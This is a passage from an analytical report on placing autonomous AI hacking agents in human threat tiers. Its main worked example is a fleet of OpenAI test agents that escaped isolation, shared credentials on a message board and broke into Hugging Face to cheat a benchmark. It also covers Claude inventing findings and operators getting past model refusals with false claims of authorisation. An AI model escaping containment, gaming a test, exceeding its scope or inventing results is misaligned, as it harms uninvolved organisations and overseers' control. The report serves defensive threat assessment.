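| Endurance | Work resumed across several days; longest unbroken run unknown | 20 minutes to more than 50 hours per operation |
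| Depth of skill | Found flaws in targets and wrote custom exploit code, otherwise standard tools | Known types of flaw, weak passwords, open cloud storage |
| Stealth | Escaped Anthropic's notice at first; sustained activity gave it away | Unknown |
| Ways of failing | Overstated and invented findings | Some targets held out against the first model |

The success counts don't show that agents got much better in a year, because the targets and the definitions of success differed. Anthropic counted intrusions that it had validated, while Unit 42 also counted data retrieved without a break-in. Unit 42's ten successes out of 25 operations are not a success rate either, because it couldn't link every one of the 25 operations to a specific target, as EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) notes.

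Counting commands can exaggerate an agent's **throughput**. In the web shell campaigns, the median gap between commands fell from 23.9 seconds with a human operator to 1.4 seconds with an agent, about 17 times faster. But one agent ran about 800 unique commands in 140 active minutes, or roughly one every ten seconds, which suggests it worked in bursts with long pauses between them. Fast commands can also be useless, so the number of targets attempted per week, reported alongside the number of successes, is a more informative measure for defenders.

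**Endurance** is also easy to misjudge. One of the web shell campaigns lasted 12 days and included more than 8,000 commands. At the median of 1.4 seconds each, 8,000 commands would take just over three hours. The real working time was surely longer, because the median doesn't reflect the long pauses, but 12 days would be a bad entry. The Cairn figure of more than 50 hours is better because it describes a single operation, although it may also include time spent waiting for scans to finish.

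Real intrusions show only the minimum **depth of skill** the agents have. An attacker has no reason to use a difficult method where an easy one works, and most of these victims were open to an easy one. The agents could adapt when the first attempt failed. One tried five ways of gaining higher privileges on a machine, and another used stolen passwords to move from a Linux server to a Windows one. Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to aim models at recently patched flaws than to hunt for zero-days, in which case the best-documented attacks would also not show the most the agents can do. Laboratory tests are a better way to measure that.

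### How far to trust the evidence

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI models, security products or both. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) warns of a shift to autonomous attacks and, in the same short post, promotes a Google product that defends against them. The findings may well be accurate, but an assessor should give more weight to counts and dates than to words such as "unprecedented" and "first".

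Investigators also see an unrepresentative sample of attackers. A campaign that fails at the first login page leaves little to report, so published cases overstate how often agents succeed. They also make agents look easier to detect than they are. Google found exploit_agent because its operator had left a server exposed, and a more careful operator with a quieter agent might never be reported. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, and its study of 832 banned accounts covers only the people it caught.

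Early reports can be wrong about whether an attack worked. In October, the security company Sophos reported a successful attack using two newly disclosed flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. It then withdrew the claim and said it had seen only a few failed attempts, according to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026).

The word "autonomous" is the biggest problem, because it has no agreed measure. Anthropic measured autonomy by the share of the work the AI did. Unit 42 applied the word to agents that relied on a person to break in first and then followed a person's orders. In September, Google called the six-hour campaign's framework autonomous but also reported that it had seen no fully autonomous pipelines. These uses are all defensible, but they can't be compared on one scale. A more useful record lists what people supplied before the attack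 and how many times they had to approve something during it. In the GTG-1002 case, people supplied a target and gave at least three kinds of approval, while in the exploit_agent case they supplied a framework and access keys and gave no approvals.

### Six ways of failing

An assessor needs to know which of the agent's failures protect the victim and which only change the damage. The assessor also needs to know which failures will last, because a tier based on a temporary weakness will soon be too low.

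#### False findings

During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. A victim's logs might show login attempts with credentials that never existed. The attacker's own records show a claimed success with no matching response from the target.

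False findings do lower the danger, because people have to spend time checking them. Anthropic called them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But a better scaffold can remove much of the problem even if the model stays the same. Cairn recorded the result of each action before the model chose another, and exploit_agent ran the exploits it drafted, so a bad one would fail. False findings will probably remain a problem for longer in espionage, because someone has to interpret the stolen documents, and trial and error can't show whether they are valuable. Intrusion reports aren't a good way to tell whether newer models invent less.

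#### Noise

Agents leave conspicuous traces. In every campaign that Dekel and Fakterman tracked, the agent organised its commands under section headings and wrote unusually detailed comments. In more than half of the campaigns, the scripts also contained visible notes explaining the agent's reasoning. These traces, together with bursts of hundreds of commands, are the clearest signs of an agent in a victim's logs. Google also found that frameworks running without restrictions are, for now, easier to detect.

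Noise lowers the danger only if somebody is watching and can respond in time. In a late-summer campaign against print-management software, the attackers, who are thought to have built their exploits with language models, hit hundreds of organisations. From one foothold they gained control of the victim's whole Windows network within minutes, so an alert read an hour later would have been little use. Agents also aren't all noisy in the same way. In the six-hour campaign, the traffic came from the victim's own addresses and looked legitimate.

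Better models may not produce less noise by themselves, but operators can reduce it by slowing the attack. Assessors should therefore avoid combining an agent's highest observed throughput with its best observed stealth in one profile, unless a single campaign showed both.

Bad exploits create another kind of noise. After the PHP patches came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 exploitation attempts on the company's monitoring servers by 28 October, with two confirmed successes, both from one address. That rate of about one success per 100,000 attempts doesn't measure how often agents fail, because GreyNoise didn't separate AI-made attempts from others and an attempt could succeed only on a server that had the flaw.

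The ratio can mislead defenders, because hundreds of broken exploits can make a flaw look harmless while a careful attacker makes one that works. By the next day GreyNoise had raised its count to six. Another company, Dream, reported that a suspected Chinese group had used the PHP flaws to break into US government-affiliated servers (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). That group had tailored its exploit to one firewall product.

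#### Misread goals

A one-line goal leaves the agent a lot to interpret. In the Cairn campaign, the attackers' system overwrote a document that members of an industry standards body were voting on. This was strange for an intelligence operation, since such a change invites attention. The agent may have been testing whether it could write to the storage and gone further than its operator wanted, or the operator may have asked for the change.

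When an agent misreads its goal, the logs show activity with no obvious benefit to the attacker, such as changes to irrelevant files, visits to unrelated systems, or an operation that stops before reaching anything valuable. The mistake can spare the intended victim, but it may also harm people the operator never meant to attack, so overall it shifts the risk more than it reduces it.

Better models should understand instructions better, but that may not be enough to prevent out-of-scope attacks. Mythos 5 could correctly describe an attack as out of scope and still carry it out. Operators can also cause such attacks by giving vague instructions, which no model can fully make up for.

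#### Correlated failure

Correlated failure should appear in the attacker's logs as many runs ending after similar steps. A victim might see repeated attempts stop at the same control. Correlated failure limits a fleet and lowers the danger to any target that can stop one copy.

The Cairn operators seem to have encountered something similar. They used Zhipu GLM 5.2 for 13 operations, DeepSeek V4 Flash for eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro for four. When an attempt with Flash failed, they tried the same target again with Pro. They apparently expected switching models to work better than rerunning the same one. This is only suggestive, because a second attempt may also benefit from what the operator learned in the first.

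Mixing models reduces the problem of shared weaknesses, and exploit_agent had several models connected to it. A better model can get past a point where the older one always failed, but its copies will still share weaknesses.

#### Dependence on a supplier

An operator who rents a model can lose access to it if the supplier bans their accounts. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the GTG-1002 campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. The supplier has the best view of such an attack because every request to the model passes through its systems. After a ban, a victim would see only that the activity had suddenly stopped, perhaps at the same time as it stopped for other victims.

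Cutting off an attacker's access to the AI model reduces future danger, but it doesn't remove the attacker from networks they have already entered. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had passed persistent access to compromised networks to other teams, who could continue without Claude.

This weakness is disappearing as open-weight models improve, since anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a group linked to China, of breaking into cloud systems and installing such a model there, where the group could work out of sight of any AI company. The group still depended on the owner of the cloud account, who could notice the extra computing and shut it down.

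#### Refusals

AI developers train many models to refuse to help with attacks. GTG-1002's operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security companies, and their scaffold gave Claude small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The Cairn operators also claimed their work was authorised testing, and neither the Zhipu nor the DeepSeek models refused.

Refusals appear in the supplier's logs as rejected requests, often followed by a reworded version. The victim may see only a pause, or nothing. Refusals reduce the danger from people who give up easily, but the attackers in these two campaigns got past them with little more than a cover story. False claims of permission are hard for a model to detect because real penetration testers ask for the same technical work.

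More capable models won't necessarily refuse more often, because developers decide how strictly to train them. Attackers can also choose the model that refuses least, so an assessor should treat refusals as lowering the threat from an agent only if its operator has no practical alternative to that model.

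## Worked example: placing the agents that attacked Hugging Face

Reports on criminals and spies usually don't give the number of agents. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is much better documented, because the victim, the developer and a group of outside investigators all published accounts. The attack was unassigned, so the assessor has to place the fleet of agents rather than OpenAI, whose staff had launched the fleet for another purpose.

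### What happened

In early July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent. In its test, ExploitGym, a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI reports in its account of the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some are probably impossible. Agents in the test, many of them stuck on such tasks, got past the controls meant to isolate them and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass.

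Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack. About 95% ran the internal model. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of the very long transcripts, so their counts are approximate.

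| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shares them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent runs its own commands there |
| Night of 11–12 July | Agents gain administrative access across several clusters, or groups of linked servers |
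| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely source |

The agents started from one compromised worker, a machine that processes datasets, and gained administrative access across clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Most of those actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). The agents still ran code on 41 workers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for several internal services. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to be connected to ExploitGym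 and a similar test.

### RAND's attributes, one at a time

| Attribute | The fleet | Tier it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | About 700 agents | OC5: above OC4's 100 people, below OC5's 1,000 |
| Elapsed time | Four and a half days | OC1 |
| Infrastructure beforehand | None for attacking | OC1 |
| Access beforehand | None | OC1, OC2 or OC3 |
| Technique | Zero-days, then standard methods | OC3, by argument |
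| Budget | Undisclosed | Probably OC3 |

RAND's figures are upper limits, so a **headcount** of 700 points to OC5, though a more lenient reader could choose OC4. The count depends heavily on which agents are included and whose account is used. Including every agent that exchanged messages gives 1,200, which exceeds OC5's limit of 1,000. Hugging Face saw only the receiving end of the attack and described a single "agent" in its timeline, so an assessor working from that account might have entered one attacker instead of the investigators' 700.

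The **elapsed time** is also open to interpretation. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's account quoted in *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. But agents taking the same test had broken into an internal OpenAI system on 26 June, and counting from then gives 17 days, which is closer to OC2. Nobody knows how long the agents would have kept going if they hadn't been stopped. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably killed the large group that stopped on 12 July, and Hugging Face then removed the others.

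The agents had no **infrastructure** prepared for attacking Hugging Face. They hijacked an application that a customer was running on a cloud service and used it as their base. They had no privileged **access** either, since anybody could have found the exposed credentials. RAND's definitions don't specify whether the computers that run the agents count as infrastructure. It seems better to count those computers as part of the budget, since they are the equivalent of a human team's food and office space.

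#### Technique

The best argument for a high tier is that the agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI describes several in a third-party program it used internally. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the release notes for a patched version. The agents may not have used all eight against Hugging Face.

Zero-days alone don't put an attacker above OC3, though, since RAND advises anyone defending against OC3 to assume the attacker may have them. RAND also lists finding individual zero-days separately from having direct access to them at scale, and finding several flaws in one program looks more like the first.

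The agents' methods inside Hugging Face were more ordinary. In the passage Schneier quotes, the company describes "a standard escalation shape" of looking around, setting up a channel for sending commands, and moving on to other systems. According to Willison, Hugging Face thinks that a human attacker could have found and used the same exploits and that the main difference was speed. The exposed credentials also took little skill to use. Experts consulted for RAND's later study of algorithmic insights rated exposed credentials a feasible route even for OC1.

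OpenAI is more impressed by the agents than Hugging Face is. It describes them as successfully attacking "hardened production environments", while Hugging Face writes of "ordinary weaknesses". Hugging Face is probably the better judge of its own systems, and it has little to gain from calling its weaknesses ordinary.

The agents' technique therefore seems to fit OC3, with their search for new flaws near the top of that tier. OC4 also requires people who can recruit spies and carry out physical operations, and the agents did neither. Nothing in the published accounts suggests the agents had the expertise "years ahead" of the public state of the art that defines OC5.

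This entry mainly describes the internal model. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated another agent's exploit on a different worker, but its attempts to get wider access failed. An assessor shouldn't assume that 700 copies of the public model would have got as far.

#### Budget

OpenAI hasn't published what the fleet cost, and it removed the agents' token budgets from the investigators' report. Developers measure a model's use in tokens, which are fragments of text. RAND's limits still narrow the range. OC2's $10,000 comes to about $14 per agent when divided among 700 agents, and OC3's $1 million comes to about $1,430.

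An average below $14 looks too low, since many agents ran for days, often with transcripts of many millions of tokens. An average above $1,430 is harder to rule out. The investigators used about $400,000 of model credits just to analyse the records, which suggests that work on this scale isn't cheap. OC3 is the best guess, but OC4 is possible.

The total also depends on which agents the assessor includes. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, most of which never joined the attack. If it had launched 20,000, an average cost of $50 per agent would have used up OC3's whole budget. An attacker who wanted to break into a company wouldn't pay for thousands of agents doing something else, so the cost of the 700 is more useful for planning a defence. That figure may underestimate the cost of producing such an attack by accident.

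### Converting the fleet into human labour

The 700 agents put in at most 700 × 4.5 = 3,150 agent-days, if all of them worked for the full four and a half days. OC3 can fairly be read as ten people working for three months, or about 900 person-days counting weekends. The agents' maximum is 3.5 times that, but less than a tenth of OC4's 36,500 person-days (100 people for a year).

The true figure is certainly lower than 3,150, because most of the 700 agents joined on 11 July and many stopped early the next day. About 21 hours passed between the discovery of the file-reading flaw and the mass stop. Seven hundred agents working for 21 hours would total about 610 agent-days, or two-thirds of the OC3 figure. This estimate is also rough, because it counts hours before agents joined and leaves out the work of those that continued after the mass stop.

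The comparison changes again if the assessor counts hours instead of days, because agents, unlike most people, also work at night. Ten people working for three months put in 2.5 person-years, or 5,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year.

| Way of counting | Labour | Compared with ten people for three months |
|---|---|---|
| 700 agents for 4.5 days, in days | 3,150 agent-days | 3.5 times as much |
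| 700 agents for 21 hours, in days | About 610 agent-days | 0.7 times as much |
| 700 agents for 4.5 days, in hours | 75,600 hours, or 38 person-years | 15 times as much |
| 700 agents for 21 hours, in hours | 14,700 hours, or 7 person-years | 3 times as much |

Counting only the recorded actions gives a much smaller estimate. Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions, an average of only 25 per attacking agent. In other intrusions, Unit 42 measured a human pace of one command every 23.9 seconds. At that pace, one person could enter 17,600 commands in 117 hours, or about three working weeks, which would be an OC2 effort. This underestimates the whole job because it leaves out research, planning and any actions that Hugging Face couldn't recover, but it shows how little of the agents' running time produced recorded actions.

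An agent can do more in a day than a person because it works faster, but duplicated work reduces that advantage. After one agent found the file-reading flaw, others in separate test runs used the same trick, and later repeats added little. The leader of a human team would have assigned most of its members to something else.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that on the afternoon of 11 July, when the attack was well under way, about 60% of the messages and files on the agents' message board concerned Hugging Face. Much of the rest concerned other ways to cheat on the test. Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned work to others, but the group still had conflicts and duplicated effort. The investigators think the group reached some milestones that no single agent could have, though they found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped overall.

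Finally, the whole fleet could stop working at once. All 11 agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early 12 July, and activity fell sharply. Members of a human criminal group would be unlikely to all quit at the same time. An operator who ran such a fleet on purpose could restart it, but only if they were monitoring it.

### Four ways to reach a single tier

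An assessor who needs one tier for the whole fleet has to combine these answers. Four simple rules for combining them give results that range from the bottom of RAND's scale to the top.

| Rule | What decides it | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attribute | 700 agents | OC5 |
| Lowest attribute | Four and a half days; no infrastructure | OC1 |
| Equivalent human labour | 610 to 3,150 agent-days, against 900 person-days | OC3, or OC4 at the upper end |
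| Outcome achieved | Administrative access across clusters | OC3 |

Classifying the fleet by its **highest attribute** puts it at OC5, alongside the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most. This can't be right, because an OC5 attacker must also be able to bribe staff, intercept communications and enter buildings, and the fleet's size doesn't show that it can do any of these. The rule would also let an operator with 100 agents move from OC4 to OC5 by launching a few more that did nothing useful.

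Classifying the agents by their **lowest attribute** puts them in OC1, the tier of an amateur with $1,000. A company that relied on this rating would settle for basic security, which Hugging Face's experience suggests is not enough. The rule underrates the agents because it treats speed as a weakness. A human operation that lasts only a few days usually involves little effort, but this one was short because hundreds of agents worked at once and because someone stopped them.

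**Equivalent labour** is better because it combines headcount and time. Its weakness is that the assessor has to decide how many person-days an agent-day is worth, and nobody has measured this for the Hugging Face attack. If an agent-day equals one person-day, the likely range runs from somewhat below OC3's labour to well above it. If it equals a tenth of a person-day, even the maximum of 3,150 agent-days would be only 315 person-days, about a third of the OC3 figure.

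The **outcome** rule classifies the agents by which human team could have achieved the same result. One capable professional with several weeks might have managed the Hugging Face part, given the exposed credentials, but would probably have struggled to find several unknown flaws in another company's software as well. Ten experienced professionals with several months plausibly could have done both, so the rule places the agents at OC3.

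A good objection to judging by outcome is that weak attackers sometimes get lucky. *Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012) notes, in discussing Sandia's threat levels, that the weakest attacker may reach the same objective as the strongest through an unprotected flaw, good timing or simple luck. The agents had some luck at Hugging Face. They found working credentials in public, and the main attack fell on a weekend. Afterwards, the company improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day.

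But luck is a weaker explanation for a fleet than for a lone amateur. Hundreds of agents trying different things will find an exposed password more reliably than one person will, and can do so again at the next company, so finding one is a capability. The weekend timing still counts as luck, because the agents apparently didn't choose it.

The placement also depends on what counts as success. OpenAI writes that the agents completed their objectives, but Wijk and colleagues found that they did not achieve their main goal, a general way to fool the test, during the period of the investigation. Judged by that goal, the operation failed, and a strict assessor could place it lower. For a defender, the access matters more than whether the attacker found it useful, since another fleet with the same access might have targeted customer data.

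The best placement is therefore OC3, based on the outcome and checked against the labour. It should be accompanied by the figures of 700 agents and 13 hours, because a defender who plans for ten criminals over several months will expect much more time to respond. The placement applies only to this fleet, which consisted mostly of an internal model running with reduced safeguards. It is also a minimum, because no one has rated Hugging Face's defences on RAND's scale, and so the attack doesn't show whether the agents would have failed against a better-protected company.

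### The same fleet in Sandia's matrix

Sandia's matrix leaves out money, which avoids the fleet's biggest blank. The scores below are judgements, since the definitions assume a human group.

| Attribute | The fleet | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Agents kept attacking for days but held back from destructive commands | Medium |
| Stealth | Encrypted much of what they sent, but made thousands of failed attempts | Medium |
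| Time | Days | Near the bottom |
| Technical personnel | About 700 agents in contact with one another | Hundreds |
| Computer knowledge | Found and exploited unknown flaws | High |
| Physical knowledge | None shown | Low |
| Access | Could not place a member inside the company | Low |

The personnel score is easier to defend for these agents than for a fleet whose copies never communicate, because they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

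The highest-attribute rule would again produce an absurd answer, placing the fleet at the most dangerous level in Sandia's *Red Team Metrics* (2008). That level combines hundreds of technical personnel and years to decades of preparation with high scores on every other attribute. The fleet matches it on personnel and computer knowledge but not on the other five attributes.

Sandia's rule is to choose the level with the most similar profile, but no level is a good match. Level 6, the third least dangerous of the eight, is probably as close as any. Its profile describes an attacker with moderate knowledge and weeks to months of preparation, but only one or a few people. The rule works best when an attacker differs from a profile in one or two places, and these agents differ widely from every profile in at least one place.

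An analyst might also object that the fleet isn't a threat in Sandia's terms. Mateski and colleagues define a threat as a person or organisation that intends to cause harm. Duggan and colleagues distinguish malevolent threats from equipment failures and natural disasters, and built their matrix only for malevolent threats. An accident in which software carries out a skilled break-in doesn't fit any of these categories well. Still, the matrix doesn't rank attackers by motive, so an analyst can score the fleet without determining what it intended.

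### What no tier captures

#### A goal that no human intruder would have

The agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test, rather than for money like a criminal or for secrets like a spy, though their exact purpose is disputed. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face concludes that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, since many had already concluded that their own tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues had better evidence on this point because they could read the agents' written reasoning.

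The agents' goal affected how much damage they did. They had administrative access and could have done a lot of harm, but they took little customer content. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, telling readers that the agent ran every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates the command without carrying it out. A defender would expect extortion or the sale of stolen data from an actor placed in tier OC3.

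It would also have been little help in predicting the next victim. Defenders usually ask who would profit from attacking them, but to anticipate this attack, Hugging Face would have needed to ask whether it stored anything connected to another company's test.

#### Discoveries that spread through the fleet

The agent that found the exposed credentials on 10 July posted them for the others. The next morning it found the file-reading flaw, and a second agent reproduced the method and shared it. The share of agents using the message board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Some agents working on the test also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

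Human groups share discoveries too, but a criminal gang usually can't redirect hundreds of people to a new target in a few hours. Agents that can do this can quickly turn one small leak into a large attack. RAND's headcount doesn't capture this ability, because it would be the same for 700 agents working in isolation.

Later agents could also use what these agents had learned. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrative access to an OpenAI system. OpenAI notes that this activity was separate from the Hugging Face break-in. The episode suggests that an incident may continue after the last attacking agent stops, even if no foothold remains in the victim's network.

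#### A victim that couldn't tell who was attacking

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system had attacked it, but not which model was involved or whether that was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* contrasts the disclosure with OpenAI's statement five days later, which supplied the missing information.

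OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. The link emerged on 20 July, after OpenAI investigated an unrelated alert and found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

So for a week after the attack ended, nobody could have said who was behind it, and an assessor at Hugging Face could not have known whether to prepare for a ransom demand, a second attack or an apology. The assessor could still have estimated a tier from the outcome. This is another advantage of that rule, since the victim could not see the attacker's headcount, budget or total running time.

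### OpenAI's warning about deliberate attackers

In its report's section on security lessons, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. It expects threat actors to refine such groups and use them deliberately, which it considers a credible near-term threat to large organisations. It also predicts attacks more sophisticated than the one its own agents carried out. It recommends no longer assuming that a skilled operation needs continuous human direction, moves one step at a time, or is limited by the attention of a few people.

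The forecast is reasonable, even though OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting the incident as a change for the whole industry instead of its own failure. Someone who deliberately ran a fleet of agents could give them a proper way to communicate from the start, restart any that stopped, and tell them to keep quiet. The agents also wouldn't put their effort into cheating on a test. With the same model and budget, such a fleet would probably do better than this one did.

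The main uncertainty is when attackers will have a comparable model. OpenAI stopped all use of the internal model on 25 July and had already locked away its weights. The public GPT-5.6 Sol played only a small part, and OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test. A criminal group renting the public version would have to get past those safeguards. A group running an open-weight model on its own machines would avoid them, but that model would need to match the internal model's persistence and ability to find new flaws.

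## Calculate when more attempts make up for less skill

The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face ranked in the same tier as ten people. Someone who deliberately runs a fleet could launch 7,000, and an assessor would have to decide whether the extra copies justify a higher tier. An assessor who can estimate the inputs can settle much of this question with simple arithmetic. The numbers in the examples are illustrative unless a named source measured them.

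| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| T | Number of targets | 100,000 or 20 |
| s | Chance that one try at a target succeeds | Varies |
| n | Steps that a try has to get through | 5 |
| p | Chance of getting through one step | 30% |
| N | Number of tries at the same target | 1,000 |
| d | Chance that a failed try exposes the campaign and ends it | 0 or 2% |
| c | Chance that the model can do every step the target requires | 100% or 50% |

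### Many weak targets

The expected number of break-ins is T × s, the number of targets tried times the success rate. An agent that tries 100,000 targets and succeeds at 0.1% of them breaks into 100. An expert team that tries 20 and succeeds at half of them breaks into 10. The agent has ten times as many victims, although its success rate is 500 times lower.

The agent's higher victim count matters a lot to a government agency helping the victims, but it is a poor reason to move the agent up a tier. The agent's 100 victims are the easiest of 100,000 targets, while the expert team's ten may include companies that the agent would never get into. The assessor should keep the tier unchanged and record the throughput beside it.

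Attacks with the same average number of break-ins can also carry very different risks. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that the copies of a worm or the machines in a botnet typically all succeed or all fail against a given target because they use the same technique. Suppose an agent tries a single exploit on 100,000 targets, with a 0.1% chance that it works on all of them and a 99.9% chance that it works on none. The expected number of break-ins is still 100, but the actual number would be either 0 or 100,000.

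### One strong target

An attacker must complete several steps in a row to breach a well-defended company. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, a single try succeeds with probability s = p^n. For five steps at 30% each, s = 0.3^5 = 0.00243, or 0.243%. An assessor who watched 20 such tries would probably see 20 failures and conclude that the agent can't complete the attack.

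If each try independently succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − s)^N. For s = 0.00243 and 1,000 tries, that is 1 − (1 − 0.00243)^1000, or about 91%.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost around $10 each on average. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost $10,000, which is RAND's budget ceiling for OC2. If an OC3 team of ten experienced professionals had an even chance against the same company, an operator with an OC2 budget would do better than that team. This is the best case for letting scale raise an operator's tier, and it depends on assumptions that often don't hold for real targets.

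### When the target notices failed tries

Suppose each failed try has a chance d = 2% of exposing the campaign, and exposure ends it for every copy. As the number of tries grows, the campaign's chance of success approaches s / (s + d(1 − s)). With the same s, that is 0.00243 / (0.00243 + 0.01995), or about 11%.

Extra copies barely help now. The campaign ends after about 45 tries on average, so an operator with a million tries available does no better than one with a thousand. As a rough rule, more tries can't raise the chance of success above one half unless d is smaller than s. Extra skill helps much more. If the agent gets through each step 50% of the time instead of 30%, the chance of success rises from 11% to 62%.

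The 11% figure holds only if the defender responds to the first alert at once. If the agents make another 100 tries before the response, success rises to about 30%. If they finish all 1,000 tries first, it returns to 91%. A fleet working in parallel can therefore partly escape the exposure limit by being fast, but it makes more noise.

Assessors usually have better estimates of s than of d. AISI notes that its simulated networks lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, so a success rate measured there effectively sets d to zero. Some evidence suggests that agents improve more slowly at staying hidden than at carrying out attacks. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had a 52% success rate at evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the newer model was much better at complete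 attacks.

### When the model can't do a step

Some targets may require a step that the model can't do at all. If there is an even chance of this, c is 50%, and the chance that 1,000 tries succeed is 0.5 × 91% = 46%. A million tries would bring it close to 50% but never above. Including the 2% risk of exposure lowers it to about 5%.

Correlated failures reduce the benefit of more attempts, but they are easy to miss when the only available figure is an average over many tasks. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model fix problems in real software. It solved 15.9% of them with one try each and 56% with 250. If every problem had had the same 15.9% chance, five tries would have been enough to reach 56%, and 250 would have solved practically all of them. The extra tries helped less than that because some problems were easy for the model and others were close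 to impossible.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the slow rise. The failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with more tries, as in the formula. The average failure rate over many problems falls much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny success rates remain unsolved even after very many tries. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula is only an upper bound when success rates vary like this. Success levels off at the share of problems the model can ever solve.

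Bay and Yearick also measured whether repeated tries at one problem affect each other. In their data, a small model had tried each of 500 maths problems 256 times in each of five sessions. After allowing for each problem's difficulty, they found a remaining correlation of about 0.0007, which is practically zero. Copies of a model seem to fail together mainly because the same thing is hard for all of them. This suggests that more attempts help an operator only when the target is within the model's reach. Real networks, unlike maths problems, can also react to failed attempts, so one copy's failures can lock an account for all the others.

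A run of failures gives an assessor only limited evidence about c. In a test that *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes, agents tried a late step, stealing an administrator's credentials, 15 times without a confirmed success. Suppose an assessor initially gave even odds that the step was impossible for the model. If the model would otherwise succeed 30% of the time, 15 independent failures raise the probability that the step is impossible to 99.5%. If it would otherwise succeed 1% of the time, the same failures raise that probability only to 54%. A short test therefore can't reliably distinguish a step the model rarely manages from one it never manages, a difference that is crucial for a fleet with thousands of tries.

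### When agents keep their progress

The calculation for a strong target assumed that every try starts from the beginning. Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so each defence they get past stays broken. On average, they fail n(1 − p)/p times before getting through every step. With five steps and a 30% chance of passing each, that is about 12 failures, compared with about 410 for an attacker who starts over each time.

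Fewer failures also mean fewer chances of getting caught. The chance of passing one step before exposure is p / (p + (1 − p)d), which is 95.5% here, so the chance of passing all five is about 80%. An attacker who starts over after each failure has an 11% chance against the same defences. An assessor should therefore find out whether the scaffold passes work between copies before counting them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their work by posting discoveries on a message board.

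Lohn's main example has 100,000 separate attackers who learn in this way. They face 15 defences, each of which takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and each attempt carries a 5% risk of detection. He puts the chance that any of them gets through at less than 5%. A later version of the paper repeats the example (Lohn, 2026).

That figure is much too low, even on his own assumptions. Lohn gives every attacker the average number of failed attempts, 285, and calculates the chance that all of them go undetected as 0.95^285, or about one in 2.2 million. But the number of attempts varies with luck, and the attackers who need the fewest are the most likely to go undetected. When the calculation includes this variation, an attacker has a 51.3% chance of passing each defence undetected and a chance of 0.513^15, or about one in 22,000, of passing all 15. On average, four or five of the 100,000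 attackers would succeed, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%.

His general conclusion holds in a weaker form. Each extra defence still roughly halves an attacker's chance of success, so using 22 defences instead of 15 would bring the overall risk below 5%.

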